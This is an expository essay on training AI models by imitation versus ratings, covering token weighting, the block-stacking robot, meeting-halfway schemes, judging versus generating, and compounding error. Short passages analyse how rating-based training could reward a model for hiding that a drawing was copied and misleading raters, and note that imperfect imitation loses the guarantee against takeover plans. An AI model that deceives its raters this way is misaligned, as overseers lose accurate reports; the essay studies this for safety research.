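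Designers can deal with this by including the dangerous question more often or by penalizing fatal mistakes much more heavily. They have to know in advance which questions are dangerous, as they do when setting importance weights for imitation. Once they know, they can collect more demonstrations for those questions as easily as more ratings.

A single rating gives "weeks" the same weight as the synonyms around it in an answer. Approval does contain information about which words matter more, but the training program needs many samples to extract it.

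### Finding the words that matter

One way to speed up learning is to guess in advance which words are important. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses *entropy* to make this guess in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The entropy at a position is −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and close to 0 when the model is nearly certain of the next one.

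Wang and colleagues measured entropy in over a million tokens of solutions by the model Qwen3-8B. About half the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had more than 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Those with the lowest were often word endings or parts of formulas. They called the high-entropy tokens "forks".

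They then trained models of three sizes with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and applied the gradient only at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy in each batch. The table compares this with ordinary training on all tokens.

| Starting model | Average of six benchmarks, all tokens | Average of six benchmarks, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
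| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Ignoring four fifths of the tokens did no harm on average and helped the larger models, while training only on those ignored tokens made performance much worse. But the 8-billion-parameter model gained very little, and all three models came from the same family. Wang and colleagues also tried Llama-3.1-8B. It got only about 1% of the training problems right, so they first trained it to imitate solutions from a stronger model. Training on forks did better there too, but both versions scored so low that Wang and colleagues called the result less convincing.

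The experiment shows that training can work well without the gradient from low-entropy tokens, but not that every fork is an important decision. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, which can be just as high when the model is choosing between "thus" and "so". A decisive word can also have low entropy if the model is confidently wrong. In the pineapple example, a model that writes "months" 99.9% of the time has almost no entropy at that position, so the method would skip the word that most needs to change.

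Other researchers have found that many high-entropy tokens have little to do with strategy. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified tokens used to plan the next part of a solution. Most of these had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were of this kind. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) looked at the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy and found mainly terms such as "sqrt" and "times", along with line breaks. It found words such as "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" among the tokens the model had given the lowest probability instead. Wang and colleagues had ranked words by their average entropy and left out uncommon ones, which may explain part of the disagreement.

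*Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) compares how surprising the chosen token was with the entropy at its position. Unlike entropy alone, this comparison depends on which token the model sampled. A weight based on it therefore varies with the action as well as the situation, and can change which action training favours.

Some evidence links forks to success. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) compared the entropy of tokens in correct and incorrect answers. The two distributions were nearly identical at low entropy, but incorrect answers had more high-entropy tokens. However, a model may be uncertain because it has already made a mistake, so the uncertain tokens may not have caused the failure. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) similarly warns that ranking tokens or relating their scores to final answers may show only a correlation. It also reports experiments that train on selected groups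 of tokens, as Wang and colleagues did.

An agent often writes a long passage of reasoning before a short command that affects its environment. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) found that commands made up less than 16% of the tokens, so weighting all tokens equally puts most of the gradient on the reasoning. By its measure, most of the training signal in the puzzle game Sokoban came from the commands, and its method gives them more weight. This seems sensible when the reasoning is largely padding, but less so when a bad command follows from a bad plan, because the decisive mistake is then in the reasoning.

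A program can measure importance more directly by trying alternatives. VinePPO, a method covered in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), replaces the predictions of PPO's value function with sampled continuations. It samples several continuations from each of several points in an answer and averages the rewards at each point. The weight on each part of the answer is the change in this average from just before that part to just after it. If 10% of continuations are correct before "weeks" and all are correct after it, "weeks" gets a weight of 0.9, while words that barely change the average get a weight near 0.

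The drawback is the amount of sampling, since eight continuations from every position in a 1,000-token answer add up to 8,000. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) argues that whole reasoning steps are a better unit than tokens. If a step's effect is spread evenly over m tokens, each token has about 1/m of the effect, and detecting an effect that small takes about m² times as many samples. There are also m times as many tokens as steps to test, so with 10-token steps, testing every token takes about 1,000 times as many samples as testing every step. This calculation doesn't apply when one token has most of the effect, as "weeks" does.

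Testing only the suspicious steps takes even less computation. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), researchers at Meta asked the model to find the faulty step in its own incorrect answer. They then returned to that point, sampled several new continuations and trained the model on their rewards. This consistently did better than GRPO and returning to random steps, without help from a stronger model or a person. The method is limited by how well the model can locate its mistakes. If the model is confident about "months", it may return to the arithmetic instead, and all the new continuations will contain the wrong storage time.

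## When a demonstration is the wrong target

Even with perfect importance weights, imitation trains a model to match the demonstrator's behaviour, and some models can't come close. A robot may be too clumsy to move as its operator does, or a model may lack the computing time that went into an expert's answer. Training then produces the behaviour closest to the demonstrations that the model can manage, which can be a bad one. In other tasks the demonstrations aren't good enough, because the overseer can recognise good work but can't produce it.

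### The block-stacking robot

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagined a person training a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person builds the tower in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to build the tower, but it can let the pile collapse in nearly the same way as the person does.

Slow stacking is clearly the robot's best option, but the person never demonstrates it. Behavioural cloning maximises the average log-probability of what the person did:

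0.95 log p(fast tower) + 0.05 log p(collapse)

If the robot could never build a fast tower, this sum would be minus infinity whatever else it did. So suppose it builds one by luck in every 1,000 trials, and training can't improve on that. The first term is then fixed. Slow towers don't appear in the sum, so the second term is largest when the robot drops the pile in all its other trials.

Maximising this sum is the same as minimising the KL divergence averaged over the person's behaviour. The KL divergence in the other direction averages over the robot's behaviour, and it is infinite if the robot ever does something the person never does. The table compares three policies, using a rater who scores a fast tower 1, a slow tower 0.8 and a collapse 0.

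| Robot's policy, apart from lucky fast towers | Chance of doing the same as the person | KL over the person's behaviour | KL over the robot's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drops the pile | 5.1% | 6.36 | 2.98 | 0.00 |
| Drops it 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 0.3% | 6.51 | Infinite | 0.76 |
| Always stacks slowly | 0.1% | Infinite | Infinite | 0.80 |

By every measure of similarity in the table, the best copy always fails. A rater would put the three policies in the opposite order.

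A discriminator doesn't help either. If it is given equal numbers of trials from the person and from a robot that always fails, a collapse has a 4.8% chance of being the person's, while a slowly built tower has none. The robot therefore earns more reward by dropping the pile than by building the tower slowly.

A few slow demonstrations would not change much. If the person stacked slowly once in 1,000 trials, the copy that minimises KL divergence, in either direction, would stack slowly about 2% of the time. The robot would favour slow stacking only if the person did it more often than they dropped the pile.

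Christiano's writing on reward engineering gives the example of a person who succeeds 99% of the time and a robot whose tower falls whenever it tries to work quickly. Under cloning, the robot's optimum is still to fail every time, despite the person's greater skill. If the person never failed, a slow tower and a collapse would be equally unlike the demonstrations, and cloning would give no reason to prefer one over the other.

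The example also weakens the main safety argument for imitation. Christiano thought a copycat was attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out most catastrophes, including an elaborate plan to take over the world. An imperfect copy doesn't guarantee this, because its behaviour depends on how training approximates a target it can't reach. Christiano added that we wouldn't want the guarantee here anyway, since it would forbid the robot from stacking slowly.

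Inferring a reward function from the demonstrations has a similar problem. If someone always builds a good tower quickly, we can't tell how much speed they would give up for stability, or whether they would prefer a tall tower or a stable one. Christiano suggested that designers would have to ask them. Raters answer such questions whenever they compare two imperfect towers.

### Demonstrators with more information

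*Against mimicry* also considers the objection that a demonstrator may see things the AI can't. Christiano thought this was not too serious, because the AI can predict what the demonstrator would do given the AI's own sensor readings. But such a prediction averages over everything the AI doesn't know, and the average can be a poor policy.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives a simple example. An agent starts in the middle of a row of squares, and the goal is at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only nearby squares, so the teacher seems to go left half the time and right half the time.

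Suppose there are 10 squares on each side and the student can see one square ahead. A student that copies these odds at each step wanders back and forth until it sees an end of the row. If it then remembers what it saw and walks straight to the goal, the whole trip takes 91 steps on average. The best policy is to pick a direction, walk until the end comes into view and turn back if the goal isn't there. This takes 19 steps on average, but the teacher never demonstrates turning back.

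Approving single steps wouldn't fix this. A teacher who knows where the goal is would approve a step in either direction half the time, so wandering and searching would get the same average rating until the student saw an end. Rewarding the outcome, here reaching the goal quickly, would favour searching.

Iterated amplification creates the same kind of mismatch by design, because a single model learns from an overseer with many assistants. Christiano later explained that *Against mimicry* was mostly about imitating an amplified overseer.

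In the pineapple case, suppose the overseer's assistants add up thousands of customs records and the overseer answers "231,480". The new model has to answer in one pass, and can tell only that the total is between 220,000 and 240,000. An ideal clone would still write an exact figure from this range, because the overseer always does, even though a rater would prefer "about 230,000". If the model considered all 20,000 figures equally likely, its answer would be right once in 20,000 tries.

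More rounds of amplification make the problem worse, because each new model helps the next overseer produce demonstrations that are harder to copy. Wei Dai thought that a designer who kept amplifying would certainly reach a point where the model could no longer imitate the overseer.

### A better distance or a larger model

One participant in the debate was unconvinced by the robot example. They argued that if the robot had a physical limitation, the person could demonstrate by remote control, using the robot's own arm, and that if the model was too small, a larger one should help. They added that the trainer could replace KL divergence with the Wasserstein metric, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so that a near miss would count as better than a complete failure.

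The metric helps if the trainer chooses the distances well. Suppose a slow tower is at distance 1 from a fast one, and a collapse is at distance 10 from both. A robot that always fails is 9.5 from the person, and one that always stacks slowly is only 1.45 away. But the best copy, at 0.95, stacks slowly 95% of the time and drops the pile on purpose the other 5% to match the person's failure rate, which a rater would not ask for.

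Another distance measure that seems reasonable brings back the original problem. Suppose the trainer compares trials by how long they last, and a collapse takes 2 seconds. A collapse then differs from a fast tower by only 1 second, while a slow tower differs from a fast one by 7 seconds, so the best copy always fails. To get the right result, the trainer has to decide that whether the tower stands matters more than how long the trial takes.

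*distance functions are hard* makes a general argument of this kind. Its author suspects that the distance people want usually depends on their values, so defining it is as hard as the problem it was meant to solve. A commenter replied that learned distances between pictures of faces work well in face recognition, and that the real problem is writing a distance by hand. For text answers, designers could learn a distance from people's judgements of which answers are close enough to the overseer's, but that more or less amounts to building a reward model.

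Designers can also choose which features of the behaviour to match, as jessicat (2016) proposed in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*. For instance, if a person answers a question with a number, the model could learn the mean and variance of their answers and sample from a matching bell curve. A robot that matched only how often the tower stands would stack slowly 95% of the time. Jessicat was unsure whether this is safe, since the model may act dangerously wherever it stops doing the task as a person would.

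A reply to the suggestion about larger models pointed out that a robot might fail to learn a policy its body allows for other reasons. It may have too little data, or training may get stuck at a poor solution. It may also have learned from its own play and never come across anything like the person's method. In iterated amplification, extra capacity also helps only temporarily, because a larger model makes a more capable assistant for the next overseer.

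### Adapting the demonstration to the learner

Another approach is to change the demonstrations. The person could stack slowly on purpose, but they would have to know what the robot can manage. Christiano noted that this may take a deep understanding of the learner and be much harder than doing the task.

His proposal in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* uses a discriminator to provide that information. It has three players: Hugh, the human demonstrator; Arthur, the AI learner; and Eva, an AI evaluator. A round goes like this:

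1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at both results and guesses which one is Hugh's.
3. Training makes Eva better at guessing and Arthur better at fooling Eva. Arthur gets no reward for the task itself.
4. Hugh finds out how Eva tells them apart and changes his method to look more like Arthur. He must still complete the task every time.

In the blocks example, Eva might first learn that a tower built in 3 seconds is Hugh's, so Hugh slows down to 10 seconds. Eva then can't tell who built a slow tower, but she knows a collapse is Arthur's because Hugh always finishes. Arthur can fool her only by stacking slowly, which is what Hugh wanted him to do.

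Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares this scheme with an existing algorithm for learning from demonstrations. In his example, a human player sometimes collects a star that Arthur, the AI player, can't reach. Eva learns that whoever collects a star is human, so Arthur wastes the game chasing stars and scores badly, even if it could match the human's score in other ways. Under meeting halfway, the human notices the rule, stops collecting stars and plays for points, so Eva has to learn a different rule.

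Hugh needs to understand Eva's rule, which is easy if the rule is a short list of weighted features and hard if it is a large neural network. Christiano suggested giving Hugh detailed feedback so that he could learn by trial and error, making the evaluator, Eva, more transparent, or having her explain her guesses. AI assistants could also help Hugh imitate Arthur, the AI player, for example by carrying out instructions such as "move to point X" in Arthur's style.

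Arthur can learn only what Christiano called the "intersection" of the two players' abilities. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur can't learn to move under this scheme, although each of them can move. More precisely, the scheme fails if Eva can divide the ways of doing the task into two groups, one that Hugh can't use and one that Arthur can't use. It also fails if either of them can't do the task. Arthur could go beyond Hugh's unaided ability only through something like amplification.

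Christiano still expected the system to keep much of the safety of imitation. Only Hugh searches for actions with good consequences in the world, when he decides how to do the task. If Eva can recognise catastrophic actions, it can also learn that Hugh doesn't take them, which gives Arthur an incentive to avoid them.

Wei Dai proposed a simpler kind of adaptation, modelled on how a teacher works with a child. The assisted overseer would gradually make its demonstrations harder and watch whether the model was still learning. If it wasn't, the overseer would return to easier demonstrations and could then try to improve the model's performance in a different way. In the pineapple example, the overseer might start with rounded estimates, move on to sums of a few customs records, and go back to rounding when the model began to make up digits. Dai suggested this to Christiano and others by email,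 and got no reply on this point.

Dai's overseer needs no discriminator, but it finds out only that the model has stopped learning, not which part of the demonstration was too hard. It also needs a way to measure the model's progress. If it measures how similar the model's behaviour is to the demonstrations, it again has to choose a distance measure. If it rates the behaviour, it is already using approval to decide what to demonstrate.

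Neither proposal came with an experiment, but researchers have tested a related idea in simulations where the student lacks information that the teacher has. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) trained a teacher that can act only on information the student could also recover. In one task, the teacher sees all the squares around it, while the student sees only three squares in front and has to turn to look elsewhere. An ordinary teacher never turns to look, so it never demonstrates this skill to the student.

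RAIL first learns a shared code for the teacher's and the student's views, in which views of the same moment get similar codes and views of different moments get codes that are easy to tell apart. The teacher then learns by reinforcement learning, with this code as its only input. The reward cannot change the code, because that would let information that only the teacher has leak back in. After training, the same policy runs on the student's view.

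In simulations, Mammadov and colleagues found a much smaller gap between teacher and student, and better students than those trained with the strong existing methods they compared against. They also describe an earlier method, SITT, which penalises the teacher for behaviour the student can't match. This moves the teacher towards what the student can do, but it changes the teacher's objective and requires careful tuning of the penalty's weight.

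These results support the general idea of fitting the teacher to the student. But RAIL's teacher is a program that learns from a known reward, and its student lacks only information. The experiments didn't require anyone to work out another system's limits and change their own habits to suit it, as Hugh would have to. No one has yet shown that an amplified overseer could simplify its answers this way without making them misleading.

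### Work that is easier to judge than to do

Demonstrations are a poor target when the overseer can't do the task well. Christiano pointed out that an imitator never does better than its expert and copies the expert's quirks. He still thought imitation could reach far beyond human ability, because demonstrators can use AI systems themselves. Training on ratings can surpass the overseer without that help, provided that the model sometimes produces work better than the overseer's. The overseer may be able to recognize such work, just as an editor can often tell which of two novels is better without being able to write either.

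Judging an answer can be much easier than producing one. An example from computer science is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. An overseer can check a proposed route through 20 points by looking at only 20 connections, but finding one may mean searching among as many as 6 × 10¹⁶ possible orders if every point could connect to every other. Some methods shorten the search, but no known method is fast for every large network. Researchers call this difference the *generation-verification gap*.

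The gap also suggests that a reward model may need less data to learn to judge well than a policy needs to learn to write well. In a maze, for example, the reward model has to learn only that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while the policy has to learn which way to turn in every square.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests this argument. It proves that fitting a policy directly to comparisons gives the same result as training a reward model first. The comparisons contain all the information about people's preferences, and neither the reward model nor the policy's new samples can add to it. This makes it puzzling that developers usually get better results when they train a reward model first.

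The researchers compared the two routes on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models. For the direct route they used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. For the longer route they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. They then ran DPO on these new pairs, so both routes used the same algorithm, settings and starting model.

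With GPT-4o as the judge, the longer route won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller parts of the dataset. A round of the longer route also improved a model already trained with DPO, without new human data. The table lists some of the tests they ran to explain the gap.

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra samples make the right policy easier to find | Nearly tripled the training set by adding posts, scored by the reward model | Almost no further improvement |
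| Reward models make better use of varied data | Trained everything on summaries from one model | The longer route still improved on DPO |
| Judging is simpler than writing | Cut the summaries to two words, so that writing became simple too | Improvement of about 1 point at most |
| Judging is simpler than writing | Scored summaries by their word overlap with a hidden human-written one, so that judging became complicated | No improvement |

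Their explanation is that training first finds a fairly simple reward model. The second stage then has to consider only policies that are best according to some simple reward model, instead of every policy the model could represent. DPO searches the larger set, because it scores an answer by adding up the policy's log-probabilities for each word. To learn these, it must in effect learn to predict after every word how well the answer is likely to turn out, which is harder than scoring the finished text. Reward models much smaller than the policy worked almost as well as those of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is the simpler task.

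The last two tests are less decisive than they look. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. In the overlap-score test, the reward model had no access to the human-written summary it was supposed to compare with, and an inaccurate reward model would help little under any theory. The researchers claimed only that they had found less evidence against their explanation than against the others. Their explanation also predicts that the gap would disappear with enough data. They did not observe this, which they attributed to the limited number of comparisons. Swamy, the lead researcher, repeated the explanation in his 2026 thesis.

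The experiments cover one task and one family of models and, like the theorem, don't compare ratings with demonstrations. But they suggest that a developer with a fixed set of judgements should learn the judge first when the answers are long and good ones are easy to recognise.

A policy trained with DPO can also act as a judge, scoring each answer by how much training has raised that answer's log-probability. Such judges tend to be less accurate than separate reward models. One explanation was that they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on this part of the account.

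Razin and colleagues proved that a policy can learn to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a fixed margin while raising the probability of a correct answer by only a constant factor. If the policy starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of a correct answer and triples it, it can rank answers perfectly and still almost never write a correct one.

Razin and colleagues tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles. The policy judged cycles correctly 99.3% of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it didn't generate a single correct cycle. They attribute the usual weakness of policies used as judges to a reliance on particular words. Raising the score of one answer may not raise the score of another that says the same thing differently, and may even lower it.

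This weakens one piece of evidence in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, which took the lower accuracy of policies as judges as a sign that their learning task was harder. It doesn't account for the better summaries that the longer route produced. If anything, the experiment shows how little a policy may learn about writing when it fits comparisons directly. A second stage of sampling would not have helped this policy either, since even a perfect judge can't find a correct sample if every sample is wrong.

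### Work that is harder to judge than to do

The gap between judging and doing varies a good deal by task. Checking an isolated fact, such as the population of Denmark, without a reference book takes much the same knowledge as stating it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier study that found no gap for Qwen-2 on a set of factual questions, but suggests that this is probably because the model already knew those facts well, not because factual tasks have no gap. It also cites work on other kinds of task in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

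Christiano's example of a task that is harder to judge is making an original drawing. Suppose the model is asked for one and instead copies an existing picture with a few changes. The model needs to look at only one picture to do this, but an overseer who wants to be sure the drawing is original has to compare it with every existing picture. At one second per comparison, checking 10 million pictures would take almost four months without a break. Giving copies a low rating won't deter the model from copying if the overseer can't detect it.

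Christiano argued that the overseer has to know more than the model about whether an action is good. Even an overseer much smarter than the model can lack this knowledge, because the model's computation contains evidence about where the drawing came from. He suggested letting the overseer see that computation. This is simple if the model looked up the original picture while drawing, but much harder if it memorised the picture during training.

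The model could also learn to list similarities between its drawing and the pictures it trained on. But an honest list may lower the rating, so the same training would reward the model for leaving some similarities out. Raters who miss a copied drawing can be misled in other ways too.

Imitation through a discriminator has the same weakness, since the discriminator must also tell an original drawing from a copy. Christiano thought the weakness might be even harder to fix in this case, because showing the discriminator how the model made the drawing would reveal that the model had made it.

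Behavioural cloning has an advantage here because it doesn't need anyone to judge the model's drawings. Suppose a human artist keeps supplying original pictures. A model that can only copy old pictures gives each new one a very low probability, so its loss stays high even if nobody catches it copying. Here a demonstration can teach something the overseer couldn't rate, as long as the artist draws something new each time.

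## Small errors over long tasks

A clone can match its demonstrator closely in every situation in the training data and still fail at a long task, because its own mistakes lead to situations that the data don't contain. Suppose a clone is trained on recordings of a careful driver who stays near the middle of the lane, and the clone occasionally steers too far to the left. The car is then close to the edge of the road, where the driver never was, so the training data don't show how to steer back. The clone is more likely to make further errors there, and each takes the car further off course.

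The same thing can happen in text. If the pineapple model writes that Denmark has 60 million people, it then has to continue an answer that no overseer would have started. Researchers call the difference between the situations in training and the ones the model creates for itself *distribution shift*, and the resulting growth in mistakes *compounding error*.

### How fast errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a limit on how much a clone's errors can add to the cost of a task. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and ε is the average rate at which the clone disagrees with the expert, measured on the expert's own runs. Over T steps, the clone's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most εT². *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that this bound is tight, since some tasks reach it.

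With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, a tenth of the largest possible cost. A clone reaches this bound if it makes all its mistakes on the first step and a mistake there ruins all 100 steps. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a 10% chance of error on the first step, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The table also covers the case where the error rate is the same at every step.

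| Steps | Clone recovers after one bad step (εT) | Clone never recovers | Upper bound (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

At 1,000 steps, the upper bound equals the largest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing.

Ross and colleagues also gave a bound that grows only in proportion to T. The extra cost is at most uεT, where ε is measured in the situations the learner reaches instead of those the expert reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong turn of the wheel adds at most one step's cost, u is 1 and the bound is 0.1. If the expert needs five steps to get back into the lane, the bound is 0.5. If the car can go over a cliff, u can be as large as 100, and the bound is 10 again. Correcting the learner therefore helps most when mistakes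 are reversible.

### DAgger

To make few errors in its own situations, a learner needs training data from those situations. Ross and colleagues proposed collecting such data with an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and the program clones a first policy from the record.
2. The current policy performs the task, and the program records the situations it reaches.
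3. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken there.
4. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can take control part of the time, so a poor policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that giving the learner full control after the first round often worked best. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros.

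For the pineapple model, the overseer would read an answer that starts with a figure of 60 million people and write the next sentence, perhaps "That figure is ten times too high." Ordinary demonstrations would never contain this correction, because the overseer wouldn't make the mistake.

DAgger is still imitation, because the expert supplies actions rather than ratings. It takes more of the expert's time than recording demonstrations once, since the expert must label new situations in every round. Its guarantee depends on whether a single policy can match the expert's labels across all the situations collected.

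### What changed with log loss

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra, showed that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic for the usual form of cloning, which trains the clone to maximise the log-probability of the demonstrated actions (*log loss*). The older analysis counted the clone's disagreements step by step. Since log-probabilities add up over a run, training with log loss fits the distribution of complete runs.

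The proof for an expert who always takes the same action in a given situation starts from the fact that the clone and the expert go through the same situations until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether we follow the expert's runs or the clone's. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, the clone's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most R times this chance.

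Suppose training chooses among N policies, one of which is the expert's, using n demonstrations. With probability 1 − δ, the clone's expected loss of reward is at most

8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, this comes to about 8.5% of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. The result depends on several conditions:

- The model can represent the expert's policy exactly.
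- The model uses the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, the number of candidate policies grows with the length of the task, and an extra factor of T returns.
- R stays fixed, as when a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If every step can earn 1, R equals T and the loss grows in proportion to T.
- The expert is deterministic. If the expert chooses at random among several actions, the error falls only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. When every step can earn a reward, the clone may need a number of demonstrations proportional to T².

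Foster, Block and Misra also proved that, under these conditions, no interactive method can improve on log-loss cloning for every set of policies. This is consistent with the earlier example, because a clone with a 10% chance of a fatal error on the first step still loses an average of 10 steps out of 100. The new theorem gives the number of demonstrations needed to make such errors rare.

In experiments with clones trained to control a walking figure and to play the Atari game BeamRider, longer runs didn't noticeably increase the gap between clone and expert. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, the clones did worse on longer strings. The expert's network also became more complex as the strings grew, which the theory allows for. Each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so the experiments met the first condition by design.

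Interaction can still help with experts who are hard to copy. In the paper's two-step task, the expert's first move is random and very complicated, but a simple second move can correct a wrong first one. A learner with only recorded demonstrations has to copy the first move, which takes many examples. A learner using DAgger can get the first move wrong and quickly learn the correction. The paper calls this example somewhat contrived, but later work suggests the problem is common.

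### Models that cannot match the expert

A small model trained on a larger model's answers may be unable to reproduce them. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measured the squared Hellinger distance between the two models' distributions over whole answers. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they never overlap.

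They showed that error amplification can return even with unlimited data. If the best policy the model can represent is at a distance of 0.001 from the one it is imitating, log-loss training on 100-word answers may choose a policy at a distance of around 0.1. They proved that any training loss that adds up a separate term for each word can amplify errors in proportion to the length of the answer, including the losses used in online imitation algorithms. A different statistical method avoids the problem in principle but takes too much computation to be practical. For a simple class of language models, they proved under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can eliminate the amplification.

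However, a small model may not need to match the expert's distribution to do the task equally well. For example, the expert's choice between "about" and "roughly" may follow a complicated habit that doesn't affect the quality of the answer. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) introduces an imitation algorithm, OVI, that makes use of this. It assumes only that the learner can represent the expert's value function, which is the total future reward expected after each action if the expert continues from there. OVI queries the expert for actions during the learner's own runs and receives no rewards.

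They compared OVI with three other methods, which makes it possible to separate the source of the data from what the learner has to represent:

| What the learner represents | Data from the expert's runs | Data from the learner's runs |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's actions | Behavioural cloning | DAgger |
| The value of each action | SPOIL | OVI |

Viano and colleagues gave each method 10 expert runs or 10 rounds of questions to the expert, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. OVI outperformed the other three, with the largest advantage when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Viano and colleagues also proved that learning from recorded runs alone cannot give the same guarantee. In this setting, combining a value-based method with data from the learner's own runs worked best. The guarantee is loose, though, because the number of questions to the expert can grow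 with the fifth power of the task's length, even when the total reward is fixed.

### Steering angles and joint movements

The log-loss guarantee is much less useful for robots than for language models, because it requires the clone's actions to match the expert's exactly most of the time. A language model can copy a word exactly, but a robot can't copy a steering angle of 10 degrees to infinitely many decimal places.

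Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If an error of one millimetre grows by 10% at each step, it reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps. Their result holds even for a stable system, in which the effects of a disturbance die away quickly. It applies when the expert's and the clone's policies are both smooth and deterministic.

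The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't reveal which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would be a poor copy of either expert. A learner that copies the expert well enough may therefore make a stable system unstable. In the paper's simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies did.

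Changing the objective doesn't help if the learner still has only the demonstrations, because the result also covers offline reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction. But it describes a worst case. The walking figure in Foster, Block and Misra's experiments also had continuous actions, yet its clones didn't get worse over longer runs. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that simple cloning works if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations.

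Developers can also restrict continuous actions to a limited number of options, such as steering angles rounded to the nearest degree. Cao and Xie (2026) proved in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the error from rounding grows only polynomially with the length of the task if the system is stable and the policy satisfies a smoothness condition. They found that simple rounding meets this smoothness condition more reliably than learned ways of grouping actions.

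Another common remedy is *action chunking*, in which the policy chooses a sequence of actions and carries it out before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking alongside demonstrations that deliberately explore more situations. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained clones on two simulated manipulation tasks. Policies that chose one action at a time almost completely failed, while those that chose 25 at a time worked. A shortage of data can't explain the difference, because the clones were trained on a continuous supply of new demonstrations.

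Researchers disagree about why chunking works. One explanation is that the policy makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to go wrong. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) tests this with policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on an earlier observation. On the Libero-90 benchmark, these policies matched chunked ones overall, despite making as many decisions as an ordinary clone. The paper still concludes that chunking reduces compounding error, but through some mechanism other than making fewer decisions.

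Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small errors to a robot's actions and measured how they grew. The errors didn't consistently shrink when the robot finished its planned sequence or when it made a new plan, so compounding error seems to be only part of the explanation. Park and Levine suggest that human movements may also depend on more than the current situation. A policy that chooses one action at a time from the current situation alone couldn't reproduce that dependence.

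### Training on the model's own mistakes

A policy gradient trains on runs sampled from the model, so its training data include the situations that the model's mistakes lead to. A clone with an error rate of 0.001 per step makes at least one mistake in about 9.5% of 100-step runs. If the program samples 1,000 runs, about 95 of them will include what happens after a mistake, while a faultless expert's demonstrations include no mistakes. If the car steers back from the verge in 10 of those 95 runs and earns more reward than in the others, training will make steering back more common without anyone having to demonstrate it.

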